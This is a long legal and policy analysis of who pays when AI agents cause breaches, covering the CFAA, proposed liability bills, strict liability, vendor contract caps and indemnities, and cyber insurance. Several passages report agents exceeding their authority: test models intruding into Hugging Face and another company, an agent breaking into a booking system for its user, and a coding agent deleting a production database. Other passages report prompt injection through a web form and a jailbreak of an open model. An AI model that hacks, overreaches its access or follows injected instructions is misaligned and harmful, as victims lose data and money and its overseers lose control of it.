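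"Unlikely to succeed" is the test courts use when deciding whether to restrain a defendant before trial, so the ruling was not a final judgment. It also concerned agents acting for human users. Comet's users wanted it to enter their own Amazon accounts, so the parties were arguing about whether a customer's permission was enough when Amazon objected. By contrast, nobody entitled to grant access had invited OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, and the difficulty there is finding a person who intended the intrusion. The Independent Tribune reports that law firms knew of no court that had decided how to judge intent when an AI program breaks in without a human directing it.

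The ruling may still affect who pays for some leaks. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent their login, and the agent exposes private data from the account. If the website cannot sue the agent's vendor under the CFAA, it may have to rely on its terms of use, which the vendor might never have accepted.

Several companies could also share responsibility for an agent released by accident. When one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, Meta blamed Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI systems, for giving the model internet access by mistake. A victim could sue both firms for negligence and leave them to dispute who was at fault. The CFAA, however, requires an intentional intrusion, and on Meta's account neither firm intended one.

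### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to fill this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Targeted News Service carried their announcement on 1 October 2026. The bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for two groups. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report from Taiwan, gives the terms:

| Who | When they would be liable |
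|---|---|
| Operator of an agent | It knows that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss |
| Developer of an agent | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill. Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

A developer's liability would depend heavily on how its duty is worded. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the plan as liability for "reckless design", which would normally require a developer to have ignored a serious risk that it knew about. The version that 葉 reports would also cover a developer that should have known about the risk but did not, which is much closer to negligence. Under that version, a developer's main defences would be that its safeguards were reasonable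 or that it had no reason to think its agent could hack. OpenAI could hardly use the second defence for a model it was testing on hacking tasks, so a case like Hugging Face's would depend on the quality of the test environment.

Deployers would face less risk of liability under the bill. The Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class presumably did not know that it would break into the booking software. He would therefore probably not be liable, and the claim would shift towards the developer.

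Congress would also have to reconcile the bill with the CFAA's existing bar on negligent-design claims. If it left the bar unchanged, developers could argue that a claim about missing safeguards is a negligent-design claim and therefore barred. A new law would probably not help Hugging Face, since US courts presume that new liabilities do not apply to past events.

Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported a day later that they had announced plans to. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

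Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, notes that one ground for a claim is a developer's failure to take reasonable care. A victim suing on that ground would still have to prove carelessness, even though the software would count as a product. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the House Democrat Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents.

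### The White House prefers lawsuits to rules

President Donald Trump's administration also favours liability, but mainly under existing laws. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that these laws would work better than new rules. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

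On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". A company that suffers a breach cannot enforce a moral commitment. Hawley called for new legislation the next day, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, Roll Call reported. Other Republicans at his hearing worried about falling behind China.

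Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if they can succeed. Claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are unpromising, since a former Justice Department official would not use the law for the kind of incident Trump wants the department to intervene in. Negligence claims are more promising, but a federal policy that relies on them leaves much of the outcome to state courts, which disagree about whether to compensate purely financial loss.

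Regulators could act without waiting for a victim to sue. Some experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat an unauthorised hack by a company's agent as an unfair business practice. That might punish the developer, but it would not necessarily compensate the victim.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability goes further than any of these measures. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares it with the rule for dangerous animals. In many places the owner of a tiger must pay anyone it injures, even if the owner took precautions. English law has an older rule for things that escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, even though he himself had not been careless.

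This resembles the case of an agent that escapes from a test. The developer creates something risky for its own benefit, and a stranger is harmed when it gets out. The stranger could not have negotiated a contract or inspected the test, and usually cannot find out what the developer did wrong. Strict liability would let the stranger recover damages without proving the developer was at fault.

Strict liability would also change who pays for accidents that careful companies do not prevent. In the earlier example of a shop that spends $20,000 a year to narrow its agent's access, customers still face an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Under negligence, they bear that loss because the shop took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the shop or the developer would pay it, depending on whom the rule covered. Supporters also expect companies that pay for all the harm they cause to take better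 precautions, though that prediction depends on assumptions about how companies and their customers behave.

The tiger rule is hard to apply to data breaches because courts developed strict liability mainly for physical harm. According to LaCasse, Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to an AI cyber incident. For other losses, he suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. Under that plan, strict liability would cover the death of a hospital patient after an agent shut down the emergency department, but not a leak of patient records.

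Removing the need to prove carelessness would not by itself help people who cannot show a loss that the law recognises. A legislature would also have to expand the list of recognised losses, which the EU's new directive does not do for leaks.

#### Customers, developers and attackers

Strict liability is most controversial when a criminal uses the developer's model. Executives discussed this problem in December 2026 at Reuters NEXT, a conference in New York, after hackers using AI had breached more than 100 companies in a few weeks. InternetUA put the attacker's cost at a few tens of dollars per successful break-in, while a victim might spend far more on investigation and repair.

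Kraft Heinz's chief executive thought self-regulation was not enough and wanted the makers of AI models to carry more responsibility, but was unsure who should pay for an attack. UPS's chief executive put more weight on the victim's own duties. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data and has to answer for it if something goes wrong, according to 中财网's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), a Chinese account of the conference. She also wanted AI developers to share responsibility for the cost of security, with the details depending on the case. She said the seven days a company might once have taken to fix a weakness was now far too long.

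A Google executive compared the question to whether computer makers should pay for crimes people commit with their machines. Google's head of infrastructure also argued that AI helps defenders because it can find and repair software flaws faster.

The comparison to computers is reasonable for a model that someone downloads and runs privately. It is less convincing for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can monitor requests and cut off a customer who appears to be attacking someone. A computer maker loses that control when it sells the machine. The comparison does not apply to an agent that escapes from the developer's own test, because no criminal customer is involved.

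### Objections and replies

#### Open models

Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of these models cannot see how people use them, and they cannot repair or withdraw every copy after a dangerous flaw appears. They may also earn nothing from most users, so they cannot easily charge them for the risk. If developers had to pay for every breach, they might stop publishing their models. Defenders would then lose access to new open models too, and Hugging Face relied on an open model to investigate the July attack.

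More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, according to 葉. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes their claim that open models strengthen defence. The British security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 to produce information useful for cyberattacks, among other dangerous material. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, but Mindgard's test supports the concern that open models can help attackers.

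A legislature could exempt some open models, as the EU's directive does for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds this software into a paid agent is still liable for the result, so a customer with a covered loss has someone to sue. If a hacker downloads the model directly, the victim has no such vendor to sue and bears the loss if neither the developer nor the hacker pays.

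#### Market concentration

Strict liability could also favour the largest companies. A vendor with ten employees might not survive one serious claim, while a leading developer could pay it out of revenue. Kahn raises the possibility that liability would push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer liable for the mistakes of every vendor using its model might prefer to sell a finished agent itself, so that it could control the agent's access and keep the profit that compensates for the risk. Businesses would then have fewer vendors to choose from, and one flaw could affect more businesses at once.

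Lawmakers could place liability on whoever controlled the part that failed. The developer would pay for a defect in the model, and the vendor for a badly built connection to the customer's database. This would be fairer to both, but it would bring back the disputes about cause that strict liability was supposed to shorten.

The EU's directive instead makes both companies jointly and severally liable. A small software firm can agree in advance with the manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek a share of the compensation from it, but the victim can still sue the firm directly.

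#### Losses too large to insure

One developer's model may run inside thousands of companies' agents. If a single flaw caused breaches at 2,000 of those companies, with an average loss of $2 million, the losses would total $4 billion. An insurer can cover many unrelated fires because they seldom happen in the same week, but these claims would arrive together. A developer without enough insurance or money would go bankrupt, and the later claimants might receive very little.

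This is a serious objection, but it does not show that a negligence rule would work better. A developer found negligent would go bankrupt just as quickly, and if nobody could prove negligence, the 2,000 companies and the people whose data leaked would bear the same $4 billion loss that the developer would owe under strict liability.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must carry private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. A pool for AI developers would let victims collect even if the responsible company failed, but careful developers would pay for careless ones. If liability were capped, victims would also bear any losses above the cap unless taxpayers covered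 them.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to charge companies for such risks before a disaster happens. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If an agent copied ten records from a hospital but could just as easily have shut down its emergency department, the developer would pay for the records and an extra sum reflecting the deaths it had risked. A court would have to estimate the chance of an event that did not happen, and developers would have good reason to contest every estimate.

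## How vendor contracts move the loss

When a deployer's own agent leaks data, its contract with the vendor often resolves their dispute without anyone having to decide whether the vendor was careless. Under the standard terms of the largest AI companies, the vendor seldom owes more for a leak than the deployer paid it over the previous year.

Suppose a clinic pays $5,000 a month for a booking agent, and the agent emails the clinic's patient list to a stranger. The clinic spends $600,000 on investigators, letters and a call centre, and loses another $300,000 because patients go elsewhere. To recover any of this under the contract, the clinic has to show that the vendor broke a specific promise and that the contract lets it claim this kind of loss. The contract's liability cap then limits how much it can recover.

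### Promises about the product and its security

A warranty is a promise about what the product will do. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. It otherwise supplied them "as is", which disclaims promises the law might imply, such as fitness for a particular purpose. If the documentation stated that an agent would ask before emailing an attachment, and the agent did not ask, the clinic would have a claim. It probably would not have one if the documentation did not specify whether the agent would ask.

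Anthropic promises less in its *Commercial Terms of Service*. It warrants little more than its authority to sign, and it expressly disclaims any promise that its services or outputs are free of errors. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates these terms to June 2025.

Promises about security are usually firmer, but they mostly concern the vendor's own systems. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI agreed to follow a list of security measures, to give customers an auditor's report once a year on request, and to let them leave if it materially weakened its security. If a hacker stole the clinic's files from OpenAI's servers, the clinic could check whether OpenAI had followed the listed measures. If an agent emailed the same files from the clinic's own mailbox, OpenAI may have followed them all.

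Confidentiality clauses raise a similar problem. Anthropic's terms treat whatever a customer puts into its models and whatever comes out as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must protect with reasonable care. But the terms also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. If the agent used the clinic's account to send the list, Anthropic could argue that the clinic had disclosed it.

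The data-processing addendum contains the duties that the GDPR requires a processor to accept. OpenAI's latest addendum (OpenAI, 2025), in force since January 2026, is part of its main agreement, as is Anthropic's. Claims under an addendum are normally subject to the main agreement's liability cap unless the addendum sets a separate limit.

### Responsibility for what the agent does

AI companies have recently begun to mention agents explicitly in their terms. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent. Customers are responsible for "actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf", and for oversight suited to the task, including reviewing the agent's actions and messages. ConductAtlas dates these duties to about 30 September 2026.

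After a leak, OpenAI could use this clause to argue that the customer had agreed to take responsibility for the email and would have stopped it by reviewing the agent's messages.

A customer might argue that an agent hijacked by prompt injection was acting on the attacker's behalf. The argument is plausible because the contract's wording doesn't deal with hijacked agents, but it is weaker if the agent misunderstood a genuine instruction.

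Google has moved in the same direction more gradually. Google Cloud added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and defined those services in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the version dated 12 October 2026 extended Google's acceptable use rules to AI agents. Customers must also cover Google against third-party claims when an agent breaks those rules.

Private users face similar terms. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions" as well as for everything they type. Under terms like these, the Australian whose agent allegedly broke into a fitness studio's booking software would have little hope of passing the studio's claim on to the developer, although consumer law might help him.

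### Losses the contract leaves out

Most technology contracts exclude "indirect" or "consequential" loss, meaning loss that results from the customer's particular circumstances rather than naturally from the breach of contract. They usually list lost profits as an example. The clinic's $300,000 in lost bookings would therefore be the first part of its claim to be excluded.

The $600,000 is harder to classify. The clinic would call it direct, because any business that holds patient data has to investigate a leak and notify people. The vendor would say that the cost depends on what data the clinic chose to give the agent.

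US courts have sometimes defined direct loss narrowly. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into an email marketing provider that held a customer's list of nearly half a million addresses. The customer claimed for the list's lost value. A federal appeals court held that this was consequential loss, which the contract excluded, so the customer recovered nothing for it.

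Some contracts lift the exclusion of indirect loss when the vendor's own security fails. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted liability for indirect loss if it broke its security or confidentiality duties, or was grossly negligent. The clinic could therefore recover the value of its lost bookings after a theft from OpenAI's servers, but probably not after a leak through its own mailbox. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, and they exclude loss of goodwill and data as well as profits.

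### The cap, and its smaller versions

Contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. After a full year, the clinic's cap is $60,000, a tenth of its clean-up bill. If the leak happened at the end of the second month, while staff were still learning to configure the agent, the cap would be only $10,000. A customer would have to spend about $5 million a year on a product for the cap to match IBM's figure for the average cost of a breach.

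OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). It keeps the 12-month liability cap and its three exceptions: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's duty to pay its bills (ConductAtlas, *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026). A security failure is not an exception, so even a customer who could claim indirect loss under the May 2025 wording could not recover more than a year's fees unless OpenAI had committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

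The limits are much lower for products still in testing. They matter for agents because companies often release new features as previews first.

| Developer | Most it will pay for a leak by a preview product |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Nothing |
| Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower |
| Google Cloud | $25,000 or the normal cap, whichever is lower |

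Google Cloud also tells customers not to use previews for personal data, and its data-processing terms do not cover previews by default. A clinic that tried a preview agent on real patient records would have ignored that warning, and a regulator might also hold that against the clinic. In May 2026, Google clarified that using a preview model inside a finished product does not cancel its other commitments for that product.

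Customers worried about data breaches often ask for a separate, higher liability cap for them, which lawyers call a "super-cap". It may be a multiple of annual fees or a fixed sum. A well-drafted one also lists the costs of notification, credit monitoring and investigation as recoverable, so that the parties do not have to argue about which losses are direct. If the clinic had a breach cap of five times its annual fees and could show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract, it could recover up to $300,000.

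### Indemnities, and why copyright cover does not help

An indemnity against outsiders' claims can be more valuable than a warranty because it often covers the cost of defending against those claims. AI companies advertise their indemnities heavily. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers claims over both the data it trained its models on and the content those models generate. In April 2026, its list of covered products included several for building agents.

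These promises cover intellectual property claims, so the developer may have to pay if a newspaper sues the clinic because its agent reproduced an article. If patients sue because the agent sent out their records, the indemnity does not apply, because theirs is a privacy claim.

A vendor's indemnity for intellectual property claims is more likely to cover a leak of trade secrets than other data breaches, because many lawyers regard trade secrets as intellectual property. Suppose a manufacturer's agent sends a supplier's confidential designs to a competitor, and the supplier sues. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from data the customer provided, and OpenAI made a similar exclusion in May 2025. Since the manufacturer gave the agent the designs, it would probably have to handle the claim without the vendor's help.

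OpenAI's cover for generated content has further conditions that suit a chatbot better than an agent. OpenAI does not pay if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature or combined the output with products that OpenAI did not supply, and an agent's output usually goes straight into email or database software from another supplier.

Customers also give indemnities, and theirs can cover data breaches. In May 2025 OpenAI required business customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they built on its models or the content they submitted. Anthropic requires customers to cover similar claims related to their data or to use that breaks certain of its rules. If the clinic's patients sued the developer directly, the developer could ask its customer to pay for its defence and any damages.

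The cap does not limit these indemnities, so a customer's liability to the developer for a leak may be unlimited, even though the developer's liability to the customer for the same leak is capped at a year's fees. A customer's indemnity to Anthropic does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement, so the customer should look for evidence of either before paying.

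### Five sets of terms compared

Microsoft sells AI assistants and tools for building agents, and Salesforce sells Agentforce. Their standard terms follow the same pattern. This table describes both companies' general agreements as of 2025.

| Company | Cap | Excluded losses | What its indemnity covers | Who answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January and November 2026) | 12 months' fees | Indirect loss, including lost profits | Intellectual property claims | Customer, who must also supervise it |
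| Anthropic (June 2025) | 12 months' fees | Indirect loss, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data | Intellectual property claims | Customer, for all activity under its account |
| Google Cloud (October 2026) | 12 months' fees | Indirect loss, lost profits and goodwill | Intellectual property claims | Customer, if the agent breaks Google's rules |
| Microsoft (2025) | 12 months' fees for subscriptions | Indirect loss, lost revenue, interruption of business | Intellectual property claims | Customer, if its use of the product harms an outsider |
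| Salesforce (2025) | 12 months' fees | Indirect loss, lost profits, interruption of business | Intellectual property claims | Customer, for its users and its use of its data |

Liability caps are almost the same from one company to the next. Microsoft accepts unlimited liability for breaching its confidentiality duties, except when the information is the customer's data, which is what matters most to a clinic.

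### How common these terms are

The contract-data company TermScout reported in March 2025, through Stanford University's CodeX centre, that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 per cent capped the customer's. A third offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Only 17 per cent warranted that the product would work as documented, compared with 42 per cent of ordinary online software contracts. TermScout works largely from vendors' standard forms, so its figures reflect vendors' opening offers rather than the contracts their biggest customers sign.

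ConductAtlas found clauses limiting liability at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, or 82 per cent. It collects the documents automatically and uses an AI model to summarise them. The platforms include consumer businesses such as the retailer Target. ConductAtlas also counts some general disclaimers as limits on liability, so the share of platforms that cap liability at a specific sum could be much lower.

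Neither count covers higher caps for data breaches, which are hard to survey because companies usually negotiate them privately. None of the five sets of standard terms above includes one, so a small deployer should assume it doesn't have one unless somebody asked for it.

### What a stronger customer can get

OpenAI's own purchasing terms are a good guide to what customers would ask for if they could. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, a supplier whose security failure causes an incident must repay what OpenAI spends on legally required notices, call-centre support and credit monitoring. The liability limits in the supplier's contract still apply, so even OpenAI may not recover everything. But OpenAI avoids a dispute over whether these costs are indirect, which its own customers might have to win to recover theirs.

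OpenAI caps its liability at only $1,000 for shops that send it their product lists to display in ChatGPT.

Large customers can negotiate because the vendor wants their business. In January 2026, the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its products. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted reports that the deal included a revenue commitment, though the companies did not disclose the terms. A customer that brings in a lot of revenue can at least ask for a separate breach cap, and even the ordinary formula would give it a large cap.

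Governments have a different kind of power because the law restricts what they can sign. US federal agencies generally cannot promise an open-ended indemnity, since that could commit money Congress has not approved. Vendors therefore adapt their standard contracts. Anthropic, for example, has a separate version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers.

The clinic has neither advantage. It probably accepted the terms by clicking a button, and the $60,000 it pays each year would cover only a few hours of work by the vendor's lawyers. It may do better by asking for terms the vendor can easily grant, such as full access to the agent's logs after an incident or a promise to report a leak within 24 hours. Those would help the clinic meet its own reporting deadlines and prove a later claim.

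### The vendor in the middle

A vendor that builds on another company's model signs two contracts, one with its customers and one with the model's developer. A&O Shearman calls the vendor's position under negligence law the "squeezed middle," and these contracts can make that position worse.

Suppose 40 clinics each pay a vendor $60,000 a year for the booking agent. The vendor earns $2.4 million and pays $240,000 to the developer. A flaw in the model then causes a leak at every clinic, and each clinic spends $600,000 cleaning up. Assume the vendor and the developer have both broken their contracts, and the clean-up costs count as direct loss.

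| | Clinics' cap is one year's fees | Clinics have a breach cap of five times that |
|---|---|---|
| Total clean-up cost | $24 million | $24 million |
| Vendor owes the clinics | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| Developer owes the vendor | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Left with the vendor | $2.16 million | $11.76 million |
| Left with the clinics | $21.6 million | $12 million |

The caps in the first column differ even though both contracts limit liability to 12 months' fees, because the vendor pays the developer only a tenth of what it collects. The vendor can also recover only one capped amount from the developer to cover 40 claims. A vendor with revenue of $2.4 million could not pay the $12 million in the second column. Unless it had insurance, the higher cap would mostly give the clinics a claim in its bankruptcy.

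The vendor has also indemnified the developer. If patients sued the developer over the flaw, the developer could try to pass their claims to the vendor, with no cap, as claims about the vendor's application. The vendor would have to argue that the indemnity was never meant to cover a fault in the developer's own model. It would have some support in California, where courts usually require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence.

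Some resale arrangements keep the caps closer together. Where a customer buys Google's services through a reseller but also has its own agreement with Google, Google Cloud bases its cap on the fees the customer pays the reseller. It will not pay damages that the customer has already claimed from the reseller for the same event. But if the customer's data sits in the reseller's part of the system, Google follows its data-processing terms with the reseller instead of those with the customer. A deployer should therefore find out whose account holds its data before it has to make a claim.

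A vendor can protect itself by promising customers no more than it can recover from the developer, or by promising more and buying insurance for the difference. The first option is safe for the vendor but leaves its customers with almost nothing. In the example, each clinic would receive $6,000 as its share of the $240,000.

### Where the terms stop working

#### Unfair terms and serious fault

Under English law, a company that relies on its own standard terms to limit its liability to a business customer must show that the limit was reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Courts consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the company could have insured against the loss.

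Courts have enforced some liability caps in software contracts and refused to enforce others. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a faulty program overstated a council's population, and the council set its local tax too low. It sued for about £1.3 million, but the contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts rejected the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the buyer claimed about £5.5 million, but the Court of Appeal upheld a clause limiting liability to the price paid, roughly £100,000. It considered experienced businesses of similar bargaining power the best judges of whether their agreement was fair.

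The clinic looks more like the council, because it had no real chance to negotiate and the vendor can probably get insurance. But the clinic may not be able to use the Act. Anthropic, for example, contracts with UK customers under Irish law, so a UK clinic might first have to show that Anthropic chose that law mainly to avoid the Act.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied to new contracts since September 2025, invalidates terms about data that one business imposes on another if they limit liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence. It is still uncertain how far the Act applies to contracts for AI agents. German law is stricter and can invalidate such limits in standard business contracts of any kind. Vendors change their standard contracts in response to rules like these. Google Cloud, for example, rewrote several clauses in November 2023 to comply with Australia's law on unfair contract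 terms.

US courts interfere less in contracts between businesses. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. It does not let a company limit its damages for wilful injury, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), but a deliberate breach of contract does not by itself remove the limit. The law on gross negligence between businesses is less settled, so OpenAI's written exception for it is useful to its customers.

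Gross negligence is difficult to prove because it means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A vendor might meet that standard if it knew for six months that hidden text in a web form could be used to extract the contents of its customers' databases and told nobody, but merely missing a new form of prompt injection would fall far short.

Customers may also have trouble getting a public ruling on these contract terms, because both Anthropic and OpenAI require arbitration, which is normally private. If an arbitrator refused to enforce a liability cap, other customers would probably never hear of it. This may be another reason precedents about agents are scarce.

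#### Regulators and strangers

A contract cannot limit a regulator's powers. The ICO could fine a vendor for poor security regardless of the vendor's customer contracts, as it fined Advanced Computer Software Group. A liability cap also doesn't reduce the deployer's own fine. The deployer may be unable to recover that fine from the vendor even if the contract allows it, because English courts are reluctant to let a company recover a penalty for its own wrongdoing.

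The cap does not bind the clinic's patients either, but the contract can determine who bears the loss after they win. If patients recovered $2 million from a developer that had a valid, uncapped indemnity from its customer, the developer could demand that sum from the customer. The customer would then bear the loss even though the patients had sued the developer, unless the customer could not pay.

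A business like Hugging Face is better placed to recover its losses, even if it has an ordinary customer account with the developer whose agent attacked it. The developer might argue that the liability cap in the account's terms applies, but the intrusion has little to do with the services the account covers.

### The argument over caps

Vendors argue first that deployers should bear the loss because they decide which records an agent can read and how closely anyone supervises it. A vendor selling the same agent to a florist and a hospital may not know what either has connected to it. If the vendor had to cover every customer's losses, it would charge more, and the florist would help pay for the hospital's risks.

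Vendors also fear losses that hit many customers at once, which would make strict liability hard to insure. Suppose the clinic has a 2 per cent chance each year of its $900,000 loss. The average cost is $18,000 a year, so a vendor could in principle cover it by raising the price of the agent from $60,000 to $78,000, and many clinics might accept the increase. But if one flaw hit every clinic in the same week, the extra fees would fall far short of the total losses. A cap on liability keeps the vendor in business long enough to repair the flaw.

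Customers reply that control is divided. The clinic can restrict the agent's access, but it cannot fix the model's vulnerability to prompt injection. It also has little leverage in choosing a vendor, because the five companies compared above offer nearly the same cap.

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to an uncapped indemnity for copyright claims over generated content, although a single flaw in its training data could bring claims against thousands of customers at once. That weakens the argument that developers cannot accept large, linked risks. The developers' best answer is that they chose the training data themselves, whereas a data leak often depends on what the customer connected to the agent.

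That answer works well for a deployer that gave a booking agent its entire patient archive, but badly for one that restricted access, reviewed the agent's messages and still lost data through a flaw only the vendor could repair. An ordinary 12-month cap limits both deployers' claims to the same sum. With a higher cap for breaches caused by the vendor's product, the second deployer could recover more, but the parties would then have to prove whose fault the leak was.

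## When a cyber policy pays for an agent's breach

A clinic whose agent leaks its patient list may spend $600,000 on the clean-up and recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. Its best hope of recovering the rest is cyber insurance, which can cover both first-party and third-party losses.

Most insurance for agents is still silent cover, according to Trout and colleagues, meaning that the policies neither name nor exclude AI and so may pay for losses it causes. The clinic would have to show that its agent's leak fits wording the insurer wrote with hackers and careless employees in mind.

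### How an insurer handles the claim

A claim usually goes through five steps:

1. The clinic tells its insurer about the leak. Cyber policies generally cover breaches that the insured discovers, and claims that other people make, while the policy is in force.
2. The insurer checks the coverage trigger, which is the event the policy requires before it pays.
3. It works out which costs the policy covers and whether an exclusion removes any of them.
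4. It subtracts the retention and pays the rest up to the policy limit, or up to a sublimit if the policy has a lower maximum for that kind of loss.
5. It may then use subrogation to pursue the vendor for what it has paid.

One policy can contain several triggers. A sample policy from Chubb (2019) has a different one for each main type of loss:

| Loss | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Investigators, lawyers, letters to patients | A suspected security failure, mishandling of protected information, or unintentional breach of privacy law |
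| Income lost while systems are down | An interruption caused by a malicious computer act |
| Restoring data | An actual security failure |
| Claims by other people | An alleged error or omission linked to one of these events |

If the clinic meets the first trigger, Chubb pays for outside specialists, a call centre and credit monitoring. It also pays a law firm to work out whether someone else, such as the agent's vendor, has promised to indemnify the clinic. It does not pay the wages of the clinic's own staff or the cost of improving security. A company like Hugging Face, whose engineers did much of the work after the July intrusion, would have to pay for that work itself.

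The clinic also lost $300,000 because patients went elsewhere. Chubb covers lost income only if an attack interrupts the insured's systems or those of a supplier that runs systems for it. The clinic's systems never stopped, so it would probably recover none of the $300,000.

If the retention is $25,000 and the limit is $1 million, Chubb would pay $575,000 of the clean-up bill. That would leave $425,000 for patients' claims and the cost of defending them.

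Some policies set aside separate money for responding to a breach. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), published on the British Kendo Association's website, has an overall limit of £500,000. It provides an additional £100,000 for legal, forensic and public relations work, and also covers notifying up to 5,000 people. That might be enough for an organisation with few members, but an agent can expose far more than 5,000 records in a single email.

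Chubb treats incidents with a common cause as one incident, with one retention and one limit. That helps a deployer whose agent repeats a mistake for several days, but it could hurt a vendor if one flaw caused leaks at 40 clinics, because a single limit would have to cover all 40 claims.

Chubb also excludes most liability that the insured has accepted only by contract. It makes an exception if someone steals or discloses protected information because of a security failure. A customer that has promised to indemnify its AI developer could therefore be uninsured for that promise if its agent leaked data without a security failure.

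### Whether an agent's breach triggers the policy

#### An outsider uses prompt injection

An insurer might argue that an attack like the one Zenity demonstrated on Agentforce involved no unauthorised access, because anyone may fill in a public web form.

That argument would probably fail under Chubb's wording, which defines a security failure as a "failure in Network Security, including the failure to prevent a Malicious Computer Act". Its list of malicious acts includes misappropriating or stealing data as well as unauthorised access, so the attacker does not need to have logged in.

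A form from Beazley (2021) has the same result for a different reason. It has separate triggers for a "security breach" and a "data breach", and the second includes the unauthorised disclosure of personal information. The form expressly includes disclosure resulting from phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks an employee much as prompt injection tricks an agent.

Some insurers have made clear that they cover this kind of breach. Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection against an AI tool to steal customer data, and says the company's cover for breach response costs applies. Of the three kinds of breach considered here, a deployer can be most confident of being paid for this one.

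#### The agent misuses access that it was given

Lawyers and insurers worry more about agents that leak data with no attacker involved. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance company Armilla AI, calls these the harder cases in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, via Claims Journal, 2026).

A policy that requires unauthorised access might not pay when an agent discloses data by mistake. The Chubb and Beazley forms do not require unauthorised access for every kind of loss. Chubb's first trigger includes a failure "to properly handle, manage, store, destroy, protect, use, or otherwise control Protected Information". A clinic whose agent emails patients' records to a stranger has failed to control them, even if nobody attacked the clinic. Under Beazley's form, the email would be a data breach if the clinic had not authorised the disclosure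 and its senior managers had not known about it.

These forms are several years old, and insurers may have changed their wording since. But a 2026 form from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund still covers the response to a "Data Breach or Security Breach", so at least one current policy keeps the two triggers separate.

Coverage can also depend on the type of data. Beazley's data breach trigger covers personal information and other people's confidential information, so a manufacturer could not claim under it if an agent sent the manufacturer's own unpublished designs to a competitor.

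Deletion is harder to insure than a leak. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had an access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that the case involved valid credentials and no attacker, so it might not trigger a cyber policy. Under Chubb's form, PocketOS could not claim lost income, because the interruption was not malicious. It might recover the cost of restoring its data by arguing that the excessive permissions were a security failure.

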